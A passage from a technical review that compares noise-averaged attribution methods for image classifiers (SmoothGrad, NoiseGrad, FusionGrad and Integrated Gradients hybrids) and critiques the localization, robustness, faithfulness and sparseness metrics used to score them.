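For the digits, the mask is the 16 by 16 box around the digit, which covers 256 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so a random map would score 0.25 on average. The plain gradient scores 0.7315, so about 187 of its top 256 pixels are inside the box. SmoothGrad gets about 212 inside, NoiseGrad 214 and FusionGrad 216. Input noise alone therefore gives about 85% of FusionGrad's improvement over the plain gradient. NoiseGrad gets just two more pixels per image inside the box than SmoothGrad, though its scores vary less between images, with a standard deviation of 0.037 against 0.048.

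Maps score higher on this metric when they are blurred to about the size of the box. Suppose the strokes of a digit cover 80 of the box's 256 pixels, and a map gives high scores to exactly these 80 and random low scores to all other pixels in the image. The remaining 176 of the top 256 pixels are then random, and about 33 of them lie in the box. The map scores 0.44 even though it highlights the digit exactly, whereas a featureless blob that fills the box scores 1.

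Bykov and colleagues had also prepared a mask of the strokes alone and one that added a three-pixel margin. They chose the box because the evidence for a digit usually extends to its surroundings. This is reasonable, since the empty space inside a 0 helps distinguish it from an 8. But scores for all three masks would have shown how much of the improvement came from blur.

#### When an object mask is a fair standard

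A mask is a fair standard for an attribution map if the network's output depends only on the pixels inside the mask. CMNIST comes closer to this condition than ordinary photographs do, because its random backgrounds don't help to predict the class. The output can still respond to the background, however. For example, a dark edge in the background photograph may look like the crossbar of a 7 and lower the score for 1. A correct map of the score for 1 should mark that edge, but relevance rank accuracy counts it as an error. The ResNet-9's test accuracy of 0.985 shows that such effects rarely change the prediction, though they may still be common in the gradient.

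Bykov and colleagues question whether a mask can serve as ground truth for natural images, because a network may rely on the background. They therefore say they will report numerical scores only for the digits and show natural images only as examples. However, the paper also refers readers to its appendix for numerical results on ImageNet, including localization.

The ImageNet masks are bounding boxes of varying size, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A random map scores the box's share of the image, so chance is 0.5 for a box that covers half the photograph, close to the plain gradient's average of 0.5479. The scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the plain gradient, probably as much because of box size as map quality. SmoothGrad leads NoiseGrad by only 0.004. FusionGrad leads SmoothGrad by 0.059, a much clearer difference than on the digits.

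#### Scores across six architectures

Bykov and colleagues also compared the methods on six networks trained on CMNIST, using the AUC, the same measure as in the grid search over noise levels. Unlike relevance rank accuracy, the AUC accounts for the whole ranking. A random map scores 0.5.

| Method | LeNet | VGG11 | VGG16 | ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 0.922 | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.912 |
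| SG | 0.940 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| NG | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.973 |
| FG | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.969 |

NoiseGrad and FusionGrad beat SmoothGrad on all six, by 0.009 and 0.013 on average. SmoothGrad beats the plain map by 0.030 on average but scores slightly below it on VGG16. In the appendix, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad also beat SmoothGrad on ResNet-34 and ResNet-101, by 0.005 to 0.013.

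Bykov and colleagues derived the accuracy-drop rule for setting NoiseGrad's noise from AUC scores on this same dataset, so NoiseGrad could be expected to have some advantage. SmoothGrad's results also depend strongly on its noise level. In an earlier version of the paper, SmoothGrad's noise was only 5% of the pixel range, half the recommended minimum. When Bykov and colleagues later repeated the comparison with noise in the recommended range, SmoothGrad's AUC rose on the three ResNets that appear in both versions, most on ResNet-50 (from 0.941 to 0.967), but fell on LeNet (from 0.950 to 0.940) and VGG11 (from 0.980 to 0.971).

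Using the better of the two SmoothGrad scores for each of these five networks shrinks NoiseGrad's lead to at most 0.006 and puts SmoothGrad ahead by 0.001 on LeNet. FusionGrad still leads by 0.002 to 0.013. The comparison is rough, since even the plain map's scores differ by up to 0.004 between the versions, presumably because the test images were different. It agrees with the grid search, where the three methods were also close together at their best settings.

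The digit scores for the four properties are the same in both versions of the paper. The earlier version described SmoothGrad's noise as set by the usual rule even where it was 5%, so the SmoothGrad maps used for those scores may also have had too little noise.

### Robustness

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map that a small change in the input can cause:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le r} \; \lVert E(x + \delta) - E(x) \rVert .$$

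The condition under the maximum means that no input value changes by more than $r$. Bykov and colleagues set $r = 0.2$ and estimated the maximum from ten random changes per image. (Their wording suggests that they subtracted the lengths of the two maps instead of measuring the length of the difference. That would be a poor measure, since two maps of equal length can highlight entirely different pixels.)

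The methods differ much more here than they do on localization. On the digits, NoiseGrad's score is 2.6 times lower than SmoothGrad's, and FusionGrad's is almost four times lower. On ImageNet, NoiseGrad's advantage over SmoothGrad nearly disappears (0.0160 against 0.0178), while FusionGrad's grows to a factor of five.

A low max-sensitivity is good only if the map is also informative, so robustness scores need to be read alongside the other scores. A map that shows the same blob in the centre for every image has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value. It would even localize fairly well on photographs, because the main object is often near the centre.

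Max-sensitivity also depends on the size of the attribution scores. Dividing a whole map by ten divides its max-sensitivity by ten, although the map looks the same once it is scaled for display. If gradients of opposite sign cancel in the average, the averaged map has smaller entries than the plain one. This improves its max-sensitivity by lowering it, even if the map is no more stable relative to the size of its entries.

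Sampling error also adds to max-sensitivity if each map uses new random noise. Bykov and colleagues don't state whether they reused the noise draws. If they used the same draws for $x$ and $x + \delta$, NoiseGrad's score would describe one fixed averaged model at two inputs, and sampling error would largely cancel. Otherwise, FusionGrad's lead could come partly from averaging 100 maps. With Integrated Gradients on the digits, SmoothGrad raised max-sensitivity from 0.0556 to 0.0585, although smoothing should lower it. New draws could explain this increase, but it is small and may have another cause.

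Testing ten random changes is also a poor way to estimate the worst case. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) studies deliberate manipulation of maps and relates it to curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. An attacker would move the input in the direction of greatest curvature. A digit image has 3,072 input values across three colour channels. If all the curvature lay along one direction, a random step would typically change the gradient only about 1/55 as much as a step of equal length in that direction. A method could therefore do well on max-sensitivity, as estimated here, and still be easy to manipulate.

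#### Stability when the weights change

Max-sensitivity measures only how attribution maps respond to changes in the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that small changes to a model's parameters can disrupt the maps too. Such changes are common, for instance when engineers round the weights to save memory or train a model a little further on new data. NoiseGrad might have its clearest advantage under these changes, since it already averages maps over small weight changes, but none of the four measures tests this.

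The two kinds of stability are related. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions about training, that a larger learning rate reduces the curvature of the network's output in the weights, and thereby in the inputs. They also observe that attribution robustness depends strongly on training choices. The ResNet-9 was trained once, with an initial learning rate of 0.001, so a different training run might change the robustness scores of all four methods.

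### Faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, one blacks out a random set $S$ of pixels, records how far the class score falls, and adds up the map's scores for the pixels in $S$. If the map is faithful, sets with a high total should cause a large fall. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between these two quantities over many random sets:

$$\mathrm{corr}_S \left( \sum_{i \in S} E(x)_i, \;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0}) \right),$$

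where $x_{S \to 0}$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ set to black. Bykov and colleagues used sets of 32 pixels, 100 iterations per image and the ordinary Pearson correlation.

In this formula, $f$ is the original trained network, without noise in its weights. A NoiseGrad map is the gradient of the averaged model, but here it is scored on how well it predicts the original network's responses. If the two models worked very differently, NoiseGrad should score lower than SmoothGrad. Instead, it scored higher on the digits (0.3635 against 0.3465) and about the same on ImageNet. This is the best evidence in the paper against the objection that NoiseGrad explains the wrong model.

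All of these maps predict the fall in output poorly, which limits the evidence. The plain map's average correlation of 0.3413 accounts for about 12% of the variation in that fall, and FusionGrad's 0.3697 for about 14%. On ImageNet, even FusionGrad's 0.0405 accounts for less than 0.2%. The ImageNet figure may be so low because the pixel sets were too small. Thirty-two pixels are 3% of a digit image but only 0.06% of a 224 by 224 photograph, and blacking out so few scattered pixels should hardly affect the classifier. If the ImageNet experiment also used sets of 32 pixels, it mostly measured the network's response to barely visible changes.

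Taking absolute values weakens the test further. For example, suppose a linear model gives half the pixels a weight of $+1$ and the other half $-1$, and every pixel in the image equals 1. The signed gradient describes this model perfectly and has a correlation of 1. After taking absolute values, every pixel has a score of 1, so every set of 32 pixels has a total of 32 and the correlation is undefined. The absolute map still shows which pixels matter, but it no longer shows whether removing them lowers or raises the output, and the metric compares the scores with that signed change.

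The choice of black also influences the result. Blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing, however much the network relies on it. An image with black dots is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may be due more to the dots than to the missing pixels. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a replacement is not trivial. The methods' scores are so close that a blurred or average-coloured replacement could change their ranking.

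### Sparseness

The measure of sparseness is the Gini index, which economists use for the inequality of incomes. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_d$, it is

$$1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_k}{\sum_j v_j} \cdot \frac{d - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{d}.$$

The sparseness score is 0 if all pixels have the same attribution and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the attribution. Bykov and colleagues include it because people find a map with few highlighted features easier to understand.

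Shuffling a map's pixels leaves the Gini index unchanged, so a map with a few bright pixels in the wrong places is as sparse as one with the same pixels in the right places. Speckle can also look sparse. The absolute values of Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel, have a Gini index of $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$, which is close to the plain gradient's 0.43 on ImageNet and well above the three averaged methods, which lie between 0.21 and 0.30.

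FusionGrad's maps on ImageNet are the least sparse and the most robust. Both results would follow if the maps were flatter, with smaller differences between pixels. The maps are still informative, since the localization score shows that their ranking of pixels improves. But flatness may explain part of the fivefold difference in robustness.

Noise reduced the sparseness of the gradient maps, but all three kinds of noise increased the sparseness of Integrated Gradients on the digits. The second result contradicts Bykov and colleagues' statement that any perturbation naturally reduces sparseness.

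### Results with Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP

The appendix repeats the comparison with two other base methods, Integrated Gradients (IG) and GradientSHAP, an estimator of Expected Gradients that usually adds noise to the input itself.

| Data and base method | Property | Plain map | SG | NG | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IG | Localization | 0.6400 | 0.6679 | 0.6883 | 0.6981 |
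| | Robustness (lower is better) | 0.0556 | 0.0585 | 0.0170 | 0.0179 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.3430 | 0.3506 | 0.3593 | 0.3537 |
| | Sparseness | 0.7641 | 0.7750 | 0.8102 | 0.8199 |
| Digits, GradientSHAP | Localization | 0.4522 | 0.4234 | 0.4707 | 0.4626 |
| | Robustness (lower is better) | 0.1965 | 0.1527 | 0.1456 | 0.1464 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.3623 | 0.3629 | 0.3650 | 0.3603 |
| | Sparseness | 0.7780 | 0.7792 | 0.8095 | 0.8200 |
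| ImageNet, IG | Localization | 0.5273 | 0.5428 | 0.5968 | 0.5728 |
| | Robustness (lower is better) | 0.0373 | 0.0084 | 0.0095 | 0.0036 |
| | Faithfulness | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |
| | Sparseness | 0.5718 | 0.5378 | 0.6013 | 0.5548 |
| ImageNet, GradientSHAP | Localization | 0.5773 | 0.4778 | 0.5913 | 0.5694 |
| | Robustness (lower is better) | 0.0384 | 0.0019 | 0.0077 | 0.0040 |
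| | Faithfulness | 0.0145 | 0.0136 | 0.0183 | 0.0195 |
| | Sparseness | 0.6111 | 0.5170 | 0.5957 | 0.5502 |

The faithfulness scores printed for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet match those for the digits to four decimals in all four averages and all four standard deviations, which cannot happen by chance with different images and a different network. Every other faithfulness average on ImageNet lies between 0.01 and 0.05, whereas these are around 0.35. Somebody almost certainly copied the column by mistake, so these values are unreliable. The version that Bykov and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2022 doesn't correct them because it leaves out the appendix.

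In the rest of the table, NoiseGrad localizes better than SmoothGrad with both base methods on both datasets. With the gradient maps included, NoiseGrad beats SmoothGrad in five of six comparisons, and FusionGrad beats SmoothGrad in all six. But adding input noise to NoiseGrad, as FusionGrad does, helps less reliably than the gradient results suggest. FusionGrad localizes better than NoiseGrad in three of the six cases and worse in the other three. For GradientSHAP on ImageNet, FusionGrad scores slightly below the plain map.

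SmoothGrad is more robust than NoiseGrad in both of these ImageNet comparisons, and with GradientSHAP it is also more robust than FusionGrad (0.0019 against 0.0040). Compared with the plain GradientSHAP map, SmoothGrad improved robustness by a factor of 20, but this is less impressive because localization fell from 0.5773 to 0.4778, the lowest localization score in all the ImageNet experiments. The maps may have become stable because the noise removed much of what distinguished one input's map from another's. SmoothGrad also made GradientSHAP's localization worse on the digits. GradientSHAP may already contain input noise, so adding more could be too much.

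The methods are hard to tell apart on faithfulness. The four GradientSHAP scores on the digits lie within 0.005 of each other, and FusionGrad ranks last. With Integrated Gradients on the digits, FusionGrad leads SmoothGrad by only 0.003, though Bykov and colleagues describe FusionGrad as significantly better on all four properties. NoiseGrad averages higher than SmoothGrad in all five comparisons with usable scores, but by 0.002 or less in two of them.

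The choice of base method also had a large effect on localization. On the digits, the plain gradient scored 0.7315 without any noise averaging, while the best score for Integrated Gradients with any kind of noise was 0.6981. By this score alone, switching from Integrated Gradients to the plain gradient would help more (0.09) than adding weight noise to Integrated Gradients (0.05).

Bykov and colleagues also show maps for a photograph of a dog from PASCAL VOC 2012. With both base methods, NoiseGrad highlights the dog's nose and eyes, which are not visible in the SmoothGrad maps. They interpret this to mean that SmoothGrad misses some of the evidence for the class. Blacking out those regions and rerunning the network would have tested that interpretation directly. After looking through more test images, they describe the NoiseGrad and FusionGrad maps as typically crisper.

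### The parameter randomization test

An attribution map averaged over many altered networks might depend less on what the original network learned. A parameter randomization test can detect this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and comparing the new map with the old one. A map that reflects the learned weights should change drastically. If it barely changes, it mostly reflects the image itself, as an edge detector's output does.

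Bykov and colleagues found that randomizing the weights changed NoiseGrad and FusionGrad maps slightly less than SmoothGrad maps. A map that depends on the network's weights should change when they are randomized, so this result counts a little against weight noise. But it could also be a side effect of smoother maps. Speckle from two different networks is largely unrelated, so it makes their maps less similar. If weight noise removes more speckle than input noise does, the maps before and after randomization will be more alike even if both depend fully on their networks.

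A good attribution map should hardly change when rounding shifts each weight by 1%, but should change completely when random numbers replace the weights. Full randomization tests only the second requirement. An experiment could test both by increasing the change to the weights in small steps and measuring the map's similarity to the original at each step.

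## Noise averaging combined with Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) and GradientSHAP responded to noise averaging less consistently than the plain gradient did. Both methods already average gradients before anyone adds noise, so a hybrid can combine up to four averages:

- over positions on the line from the reference input to the input, as in IG
- over reference inputs, as in Expected Gradients (EG)
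- over noisy copies of the input, as in SmoothGrad
- over noisy copies of the weights, as in NoiseGrad

All the hybrids fit one formula. Writing $\partial_i f$ for the derivative with respect to feature $i$, the score is

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left( (x_i + \xi_i - x'_i) \; \partial_i f\left(x' + \alpha (x + \xi - x');\, W'\right) \right).$$

The position $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the reference input $x'$ comes from a distribution $D$, $\xi$ is Gaussian input noise, and $W'$ is a noisy copy of the weights. Setting a noise level to zero, or using a single reference input, removes the corresponding average. SmoothGrad with plain gradients is not a special case, because it lacks the factor in front of the derivative.

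### What the scores add up to

For each draw of $x'$, $\xi$ and $W'$, averaging over $\alpha$ gives an ordinary IG map. By completeness, its scores sum to $f(x + \xi; W') - f(x'; W')$. Averaging this difference over the draws gives the sum of each hybrid's scores. In the table, $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E} f(x; W')$ is the averaged model.

| Method | Random quantities | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
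| IG | $\alpha$ | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| EG | $\alpha, x'$ | $f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(x')$ |
| SmoothGrad with IG | $\alpha, \xi$ | $\mathbb{E} f(x + \xi) - f(x')$ |
| SmoothGrad with EG | $\alpha, x', \xi$ | $\mathbb{E} f(x + \xi) - \mathbb{E} f(x')$ |
| NoiseGrad with IG | $\alpha, W'$ | $\bar f(x) - \bar f(x')$ |
| FusionGrad with IG | $\alpha, \xi, W'$ | $\mathbb{E} \bar f(x + \xi) - \bar f(x')$ |

With input noise or weight noise, the attributions generally don't sum to the original model's $f(x) - f(x')$. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(2.0, 2.1)$ with the reference input $(0, 0)$, the IG map is $(2, 0)$, which sums to the change in output, 2. Input noise of 0.4 changes the map to $(1.03, 0.79)$, which sums to 1.82. Weight noise of 0.2 gives the same map to two decimals, because 20% noise on a weight that multiplies a feature near 2 changes the product by about 0.4.

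The missing 0.18 is a real difference between the averaged function and the original. Noise lowers the minimum of two numbers on average, so the averaged output is lower than the original output. IG users often compare the total attribution with $f(x) - f(x')$ to check whether they used enough steps. With a noisy hybrid, that check shows an error of 9% here even if the integral is exact. Checking completeness separately for each noisy copy avoids the problem.

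NoiseGrad with IG gives exactly the IG map of the averaged model, because IG is linear in the model and weight noise leaves $x$ and $x'$ unchanged. SmoothGrad with IG would give the IG map of the input-smoothed model only if it shifted the whole line by $\xi$, including the reference input, and kept the factor $x_i - x'_i$ fixed. In the example, the scores would then sum to 2.05 instead of 1.82.

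### Gaussian reference inputs do not turn Expected Gradients into SmoothGrad

Suppose one runs EG with reference inputs drawn from a Gaussian centred on $x$. Like SmoothGrad, the method then averages gradients at noisy points around the input, and it is tempting to treat the two as versions of each other. The derivation below does not come from the papers discussed here, but it needs only Stein's lemma. For Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, the lemma states that

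$$\mathbb{E}\left(\varepsilon_i \, g(\varepsilon)\right) = \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\right).$$

Let $x' = x + \varepsilon$. Then $x_i - x'_i = -\varepsilon_i$, and the points on the line are $x + \beta \varepsilon$, where $\beta = 1 - \alpha$ is again uniform between 0 and 1. The EG score is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left(\varepsilon_i \, \partial_i f(x + \beta \varepsilon)\right) = -\sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left(\beta \, \partial_i^2 f(x + \beta \varepsilon)\right).$$

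The score depends on second derivatives, whereas SmoothGrad averages first derivatives. (A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece, so for these networks the right-hand side means the second derivative of the blurred function.) For example, SmoothGrad applied to a linear model returns the model's weights, while EG with these reference inputs gives every feature a score of zero.

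For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $\sigma = 0.4$, the EG map at $(2.0, 2.1)$ is $(0.09, 0.09)$, compared with SmoothGrad's $(0.57, 0.43)$. At $(1, 3)$ the EG map is $(0, 0)$ to two decimals, although the output there depends only on $x_1$. The reference values lie above and below $x_i$ equally often, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ changes sign and the first-order effects cancel. Without that factor, the average would be SmoothGrad with a noise level drawn uniformly between 0 and $\sigma$.

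Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, used SmoothGrad's noise distribution to generate reference inputs for IG. They cut the noise off at the limits of the pixel range, so Stein's lemma holds only approximately. A map from one such reference input can still look informative. For a linear model with weights $w$, each score is $-\varepsilon_i w_i$, whose absolute value averages $0.80\,\sigma |w_i|$. The map's brightness therefore reflects the size of the weights, but averaging over more reference inputs shrinks the signed scores.

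Stein's lemma also explains what input noise does to ordinary IG. It splits the score of SmoothGrad with IG into two parts:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \, \mathbb{E}\left(\partial_i f(z)\right) + \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left(\alpha \, \partial_i^2 f(z)\right), \qquad z = x' + \alpha(x + \xi - x').$$

The first part is an IG score with averaged gradients, and the second is a curvature term. At $(2.0, 2.1)$, with the reference input at the origin, the first part is $(1.14, 0.90)$ and the second subtracts 0.11 from each entry. For a black pixel and a black reference input, only the curvature term remains. Input noise can therefore make the black parts of a camera visible in an IG map, but only where the model's output curves with respect to those pixels. If the output is linear in a black pixel, the pixel's score stays at zero however strongly the output depends on it.

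### How software adds the noise

GradientSHAP estimates Expected Gradients by random sampling. For each gradient, it draws a new reference input and a new position on the line between that reference and the input. If noise is added to the input, each gradient can also use a new noisy copy. Computing a full integral for every combination of noisy copy and reference input takes far more time. For example, eight noisy copies, six reference inputs and 20 steps per line require 960 gradients.

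The attribution library SHAP implements this in its GradientExplainer, which draws the reference inputs from a background dataset. According to its documentation, the optional `local_smoothing` setting is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to the input. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, offers the same option in GradientShap. Both libraries set the noise to zero by default, so GradientSHAP adds input noise only if the user enables it. A paper that applies SmoothGrad to GradientSHAP should report this setting, because the variances of the two noise sources add.

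Captum's NoiseTunnel adds input noise to almost any attribution method. It runs the method on several noisy copies of the input and returns the mean, the mean of the squares or the variance of the maps. With IG it leaves the reference input unchanged, as in the third row of the table above. Its default standard deviation of 1 is about 21% of the pixel range for images with standard ImageNet preprocessing, close to the level recommended for SmoothGrad, but it is the entire range for pixel values between 0 and 1.

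Neither library documents an option for weight noise. To combine NoiseGrad with their methods, users have to write the loop over noisy networks themselves.

### Infidelity and the effect of smoothing

The earliest systematic evidence on noisy IG comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They defined infidelity as the squared error of a map when one uses it to predict changes in the output. If $I$ is a random amount subtracted from the input and $\Phi$ is the map, infidelity is

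$$\mathbb{E}_I \left( I^\top \Phi(x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right) \right)^2 .$$

Like faithfulness correlation, this measure compares predicted with actual changes, but it allows any kind of perturbation and penalizes wrong magnitudes as well as wrong ordering. The best map depends on $I$. Yeh and colleagues show that it approaches the plain gradient for tiny changes to single features. For Gaussian perturbations around $x$, the best map is SmoothGrad's limit, because minimizing the squared error amounts to fitting a linear model to the outputs on noisy inputs. With the same Gaussian samples, EG measures curvature instead.

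A toy function in the paper illustrates why smoothing can reduce infidelity. It has two features, $a$ and $b$, and its gradient alternates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in narrow stripes. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that $b$ is irrelevant, but raising $b$ by 4 raises the output to 18. Averaging over many stripes gives a gradient of $(0.5, 0.5)$, which predicts this increase of 2 exactly. For a change in $b$ of 0.05, the plain gradient is the better predictor because the point stays within its stripe. Smoothing can therefore make a map more faithful only for sufficiently large perturbations.

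Yeh and colleagues also prove a bound for smoothed maps. The infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original map around $x$. The constant $C_1$ is small if the model's responses vary little between neighbouring inputs compared with the map's errors. The constant $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if the map's errors at neighbouring inputs have opposite signs and cancel. Smoothing is certain to help only if the fraction is below 1. With $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, cancellation has to remove at least 40% of the squared error. The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the proof needs $C_1 < 1/4$, since the bound is otherwise negative or undefined.

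The experiments averaged each map over 200 noisy inputs, using uniform instead of Gaussian noise that changed each input value by at most 0.2. They evaluated 50 images per dataset and scaled all maps to length 1 before computing max-sensitivity, so a method could not look stable just because its scores were small. The "local" rows use gradients or, for IG, the average gradient along the line. The other rows multiply these by the difference from a black reference input. Lower scores are better throughout.

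| Data | Base method | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, local | Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Digits, local | IG | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| Digits | Gradient | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Digits | IG | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
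| CIFAR-10 | IG | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | IG | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing improved max-sensitivity much more reliably than infidelity. For IG, it reduced infidelity by 45% in the local test on digits, but by less than 1% on CIFAR-10. Scores with and without smoothing were tied for the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and for Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet, contrary to the claim in the text that smoothing improved both measures for every base method and dataset.

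The choice of method mattered more than the noise. On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP, which estimates scores by switching sets of pixels on and off, had an infidelity of 5.78 without smoothing. Yeh and colleagues did not test a smoothed version. A map optimized directly to minimize infidelity scored 2.27. On digits, increasing the noise radius from 0.1 to 2.0 first lowered infidelity and then raised it, while max-sensitivity kept falling.

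In a small user study, maps with lower infidelity were also more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one that relied only on the image and one that relied only on the caption. Sixteen participants looked at attribution maps and guessed which half of the picture the classifier was using. Each type of map received 32 guesses, so the reported accuracies correspond to 15 correct answers for the plain gradient, 16 for SmoothGrad, 17 for IG and 28 for the map optimized for infidelity. Accuracy rose as infidelity fell, which Yeh and colleagues take as support for the measure. However, smoothing the gradient cut its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but added only one correct answer, bringing the total to the 16 expected from random guessing.

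### Averages, squares and variances in remove-and-retrain

Besides the mean of noisy IG maps, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the mean of the squared scores and the variance of the scores. These two alternatives can rank pixels in the opposite order from the mean. Suppose one pixel scores 0.1 in every noisy copy, while another scores $+1$ in half the copies and $-1$ in the rest. The signed mean ranks the first pixel higher, at 0.1 against 0. The mean square ranks the second higher, at 1 against 0.01, and so does the variance, at 1 against 0. Both alternatives give up completeness, and because the mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, they produce nearly the same map when the variance is much larger than the squared mean.

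Their test, remove-and-retrain, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the map found the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Without retraining, as in simpler deletion tests, accuracy may fall only because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. Retraining had a large effect. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, a retrained ResNet-50 still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77% on intact images.

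On three image datasets, the signed average of noisy IG maps did no better than choosing pixels at random, while the squared and variance versions did clearly better. The same was true when the base method was the gradient or Guided Backpropagation. These results count against the signed average, which is the version that SmoothGrad's formula describes and the one whose total can be interpreted.

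Remove-and-retrain tests a different network from the one the map explains, and the new network may use features that the original ignored. It can also learn from the shape of the replaced region. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped silhouette that the new network can still classify, so a map that localizes the object precisely could score badly. The two more recent evaluations below avoid these problems by removing pixels without retraining, but they again give the original network images unlike its training data.

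### Noise and weighted reference inputs

EG gives every reference input the same weight, although some produce much better maps than others. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting the reference inputs separately for each image. The method computes an IG map from each reference input and counts how many of the map's top pixels it has to mask to halve the class score. The weight is inversely proportional to that count. If halving the score takes 1,000 pixels with one map and 4,000 with another, the first map's reference input gets four times the weight of the second's. The attributions still satisfy a form of completeness, because they sum to $f(x)$ minus the weighted average output over the reference inputs.

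They used six reference inputs: a black image, a white image, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two images of random noise. Their "Expected Gradients" is the unweighted average over these six, whereas the original method draws reference inputs from data. The results could therefore differ with real photographs.

In an appendix, Tran and colleagues add input noise to both methods. For each reference input, they average IG over eight noisy copies with noise of 15% of the pixel range. They tested seven networks, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer, on correctly classified images. Overlap takes the top pixels, up to the size of the object's mask, and measures the share inside the mask, averaged over different cut-offs. Deletion is the average class confidence while one masks pixels from the highest score down, so lower is better. These are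 means over the seven networks:

| Method | Overlap | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EG | 0.4071 | 0.0575 |
| Weighted IG | 0.4554 | 0.0428 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.4820 | 0.0799 |
| EG with input noise | 0.4850 | 0.0241 |
| Weighted IG with input noise | 0.5190 | 0.0183 |

Input noise improved both Integrated Gradients (IG) and Expected Gradients (EG). It helped EG more than weighting did, raising its Overlap by 0.078 compared with 0.048. Combining noise and weighting gave the best result. Weighted IG with noise beat SmoothGrad on both measures in all seven networks.

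EG with noise had a mean Overlap only 0.003 higher than SmoothGrad's, and it scored lower in four of the seven networks. Tran and colleagues describe all improvements in the pooled results as significant, but such a small and inconsistent difference is a poor reason to choose the hybrid. The hybrid also takes much more computation, since it averages 48 complete IG maps per image.

On Deletion, EG with noise scores far better than SmoothGrad, but the comparison is uneven. Masking a pixel changes it from its current value to a fixed one, and the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in EG accounts for the size of that change. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, which lack this factor. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing maps with this factor separately from maps without it. Multiplying the SmoothGrad map by the difference between the input and a reference would have shown how much of the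 gap comes from averaging along the line between them.

Weighted IG's lead on Deletion also comes partly from its design, because its weights depend on how quickly masking lowers the class score. Its lead on Overlap is better evidence, since the weights don't use the object masks. Without noise, Weighted IG took about 3.45 seconds per image compared with 0.60 for EG, so Tran and colleagues present it as a way to trade speed for quality.

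Tran and colleagues also improved these maps without input noise by using IDGI, which divides each step's change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. Averaged over the six reference inputs, IDGI reached an Overlap of 0.6121, well above all the SmoothGrad hybrids, but its Deletion score of 0.0526 was worse than those of the noisy versions of EG and Weighted IG.

### Entropy-regularized paths and measures of noise

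Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to obtain the stability of SmoothGrad without noisy copies. Their method, ERIG, also divides the change in output at each step along the line among the features. With $g_i$ for the derivative and $\delta f$ for the change in output at that step, feature $i$ receives

$$\frac{\exp(g_i^2 / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2 / \tau)} \; \delta f .$$

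The shares at each step add up to 1, so the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, as in IG. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the method divides the change among features. A low temperature gives nearly all of it to the features with the largest gradients, while a very high one gives every feature the same share. Myana and colleagues prove that their bound on the instability caused by changing shares is proportional to $1/\tau$. They recommend $\tau = 3$ because a very high temperature would make the map stable but uninformative.

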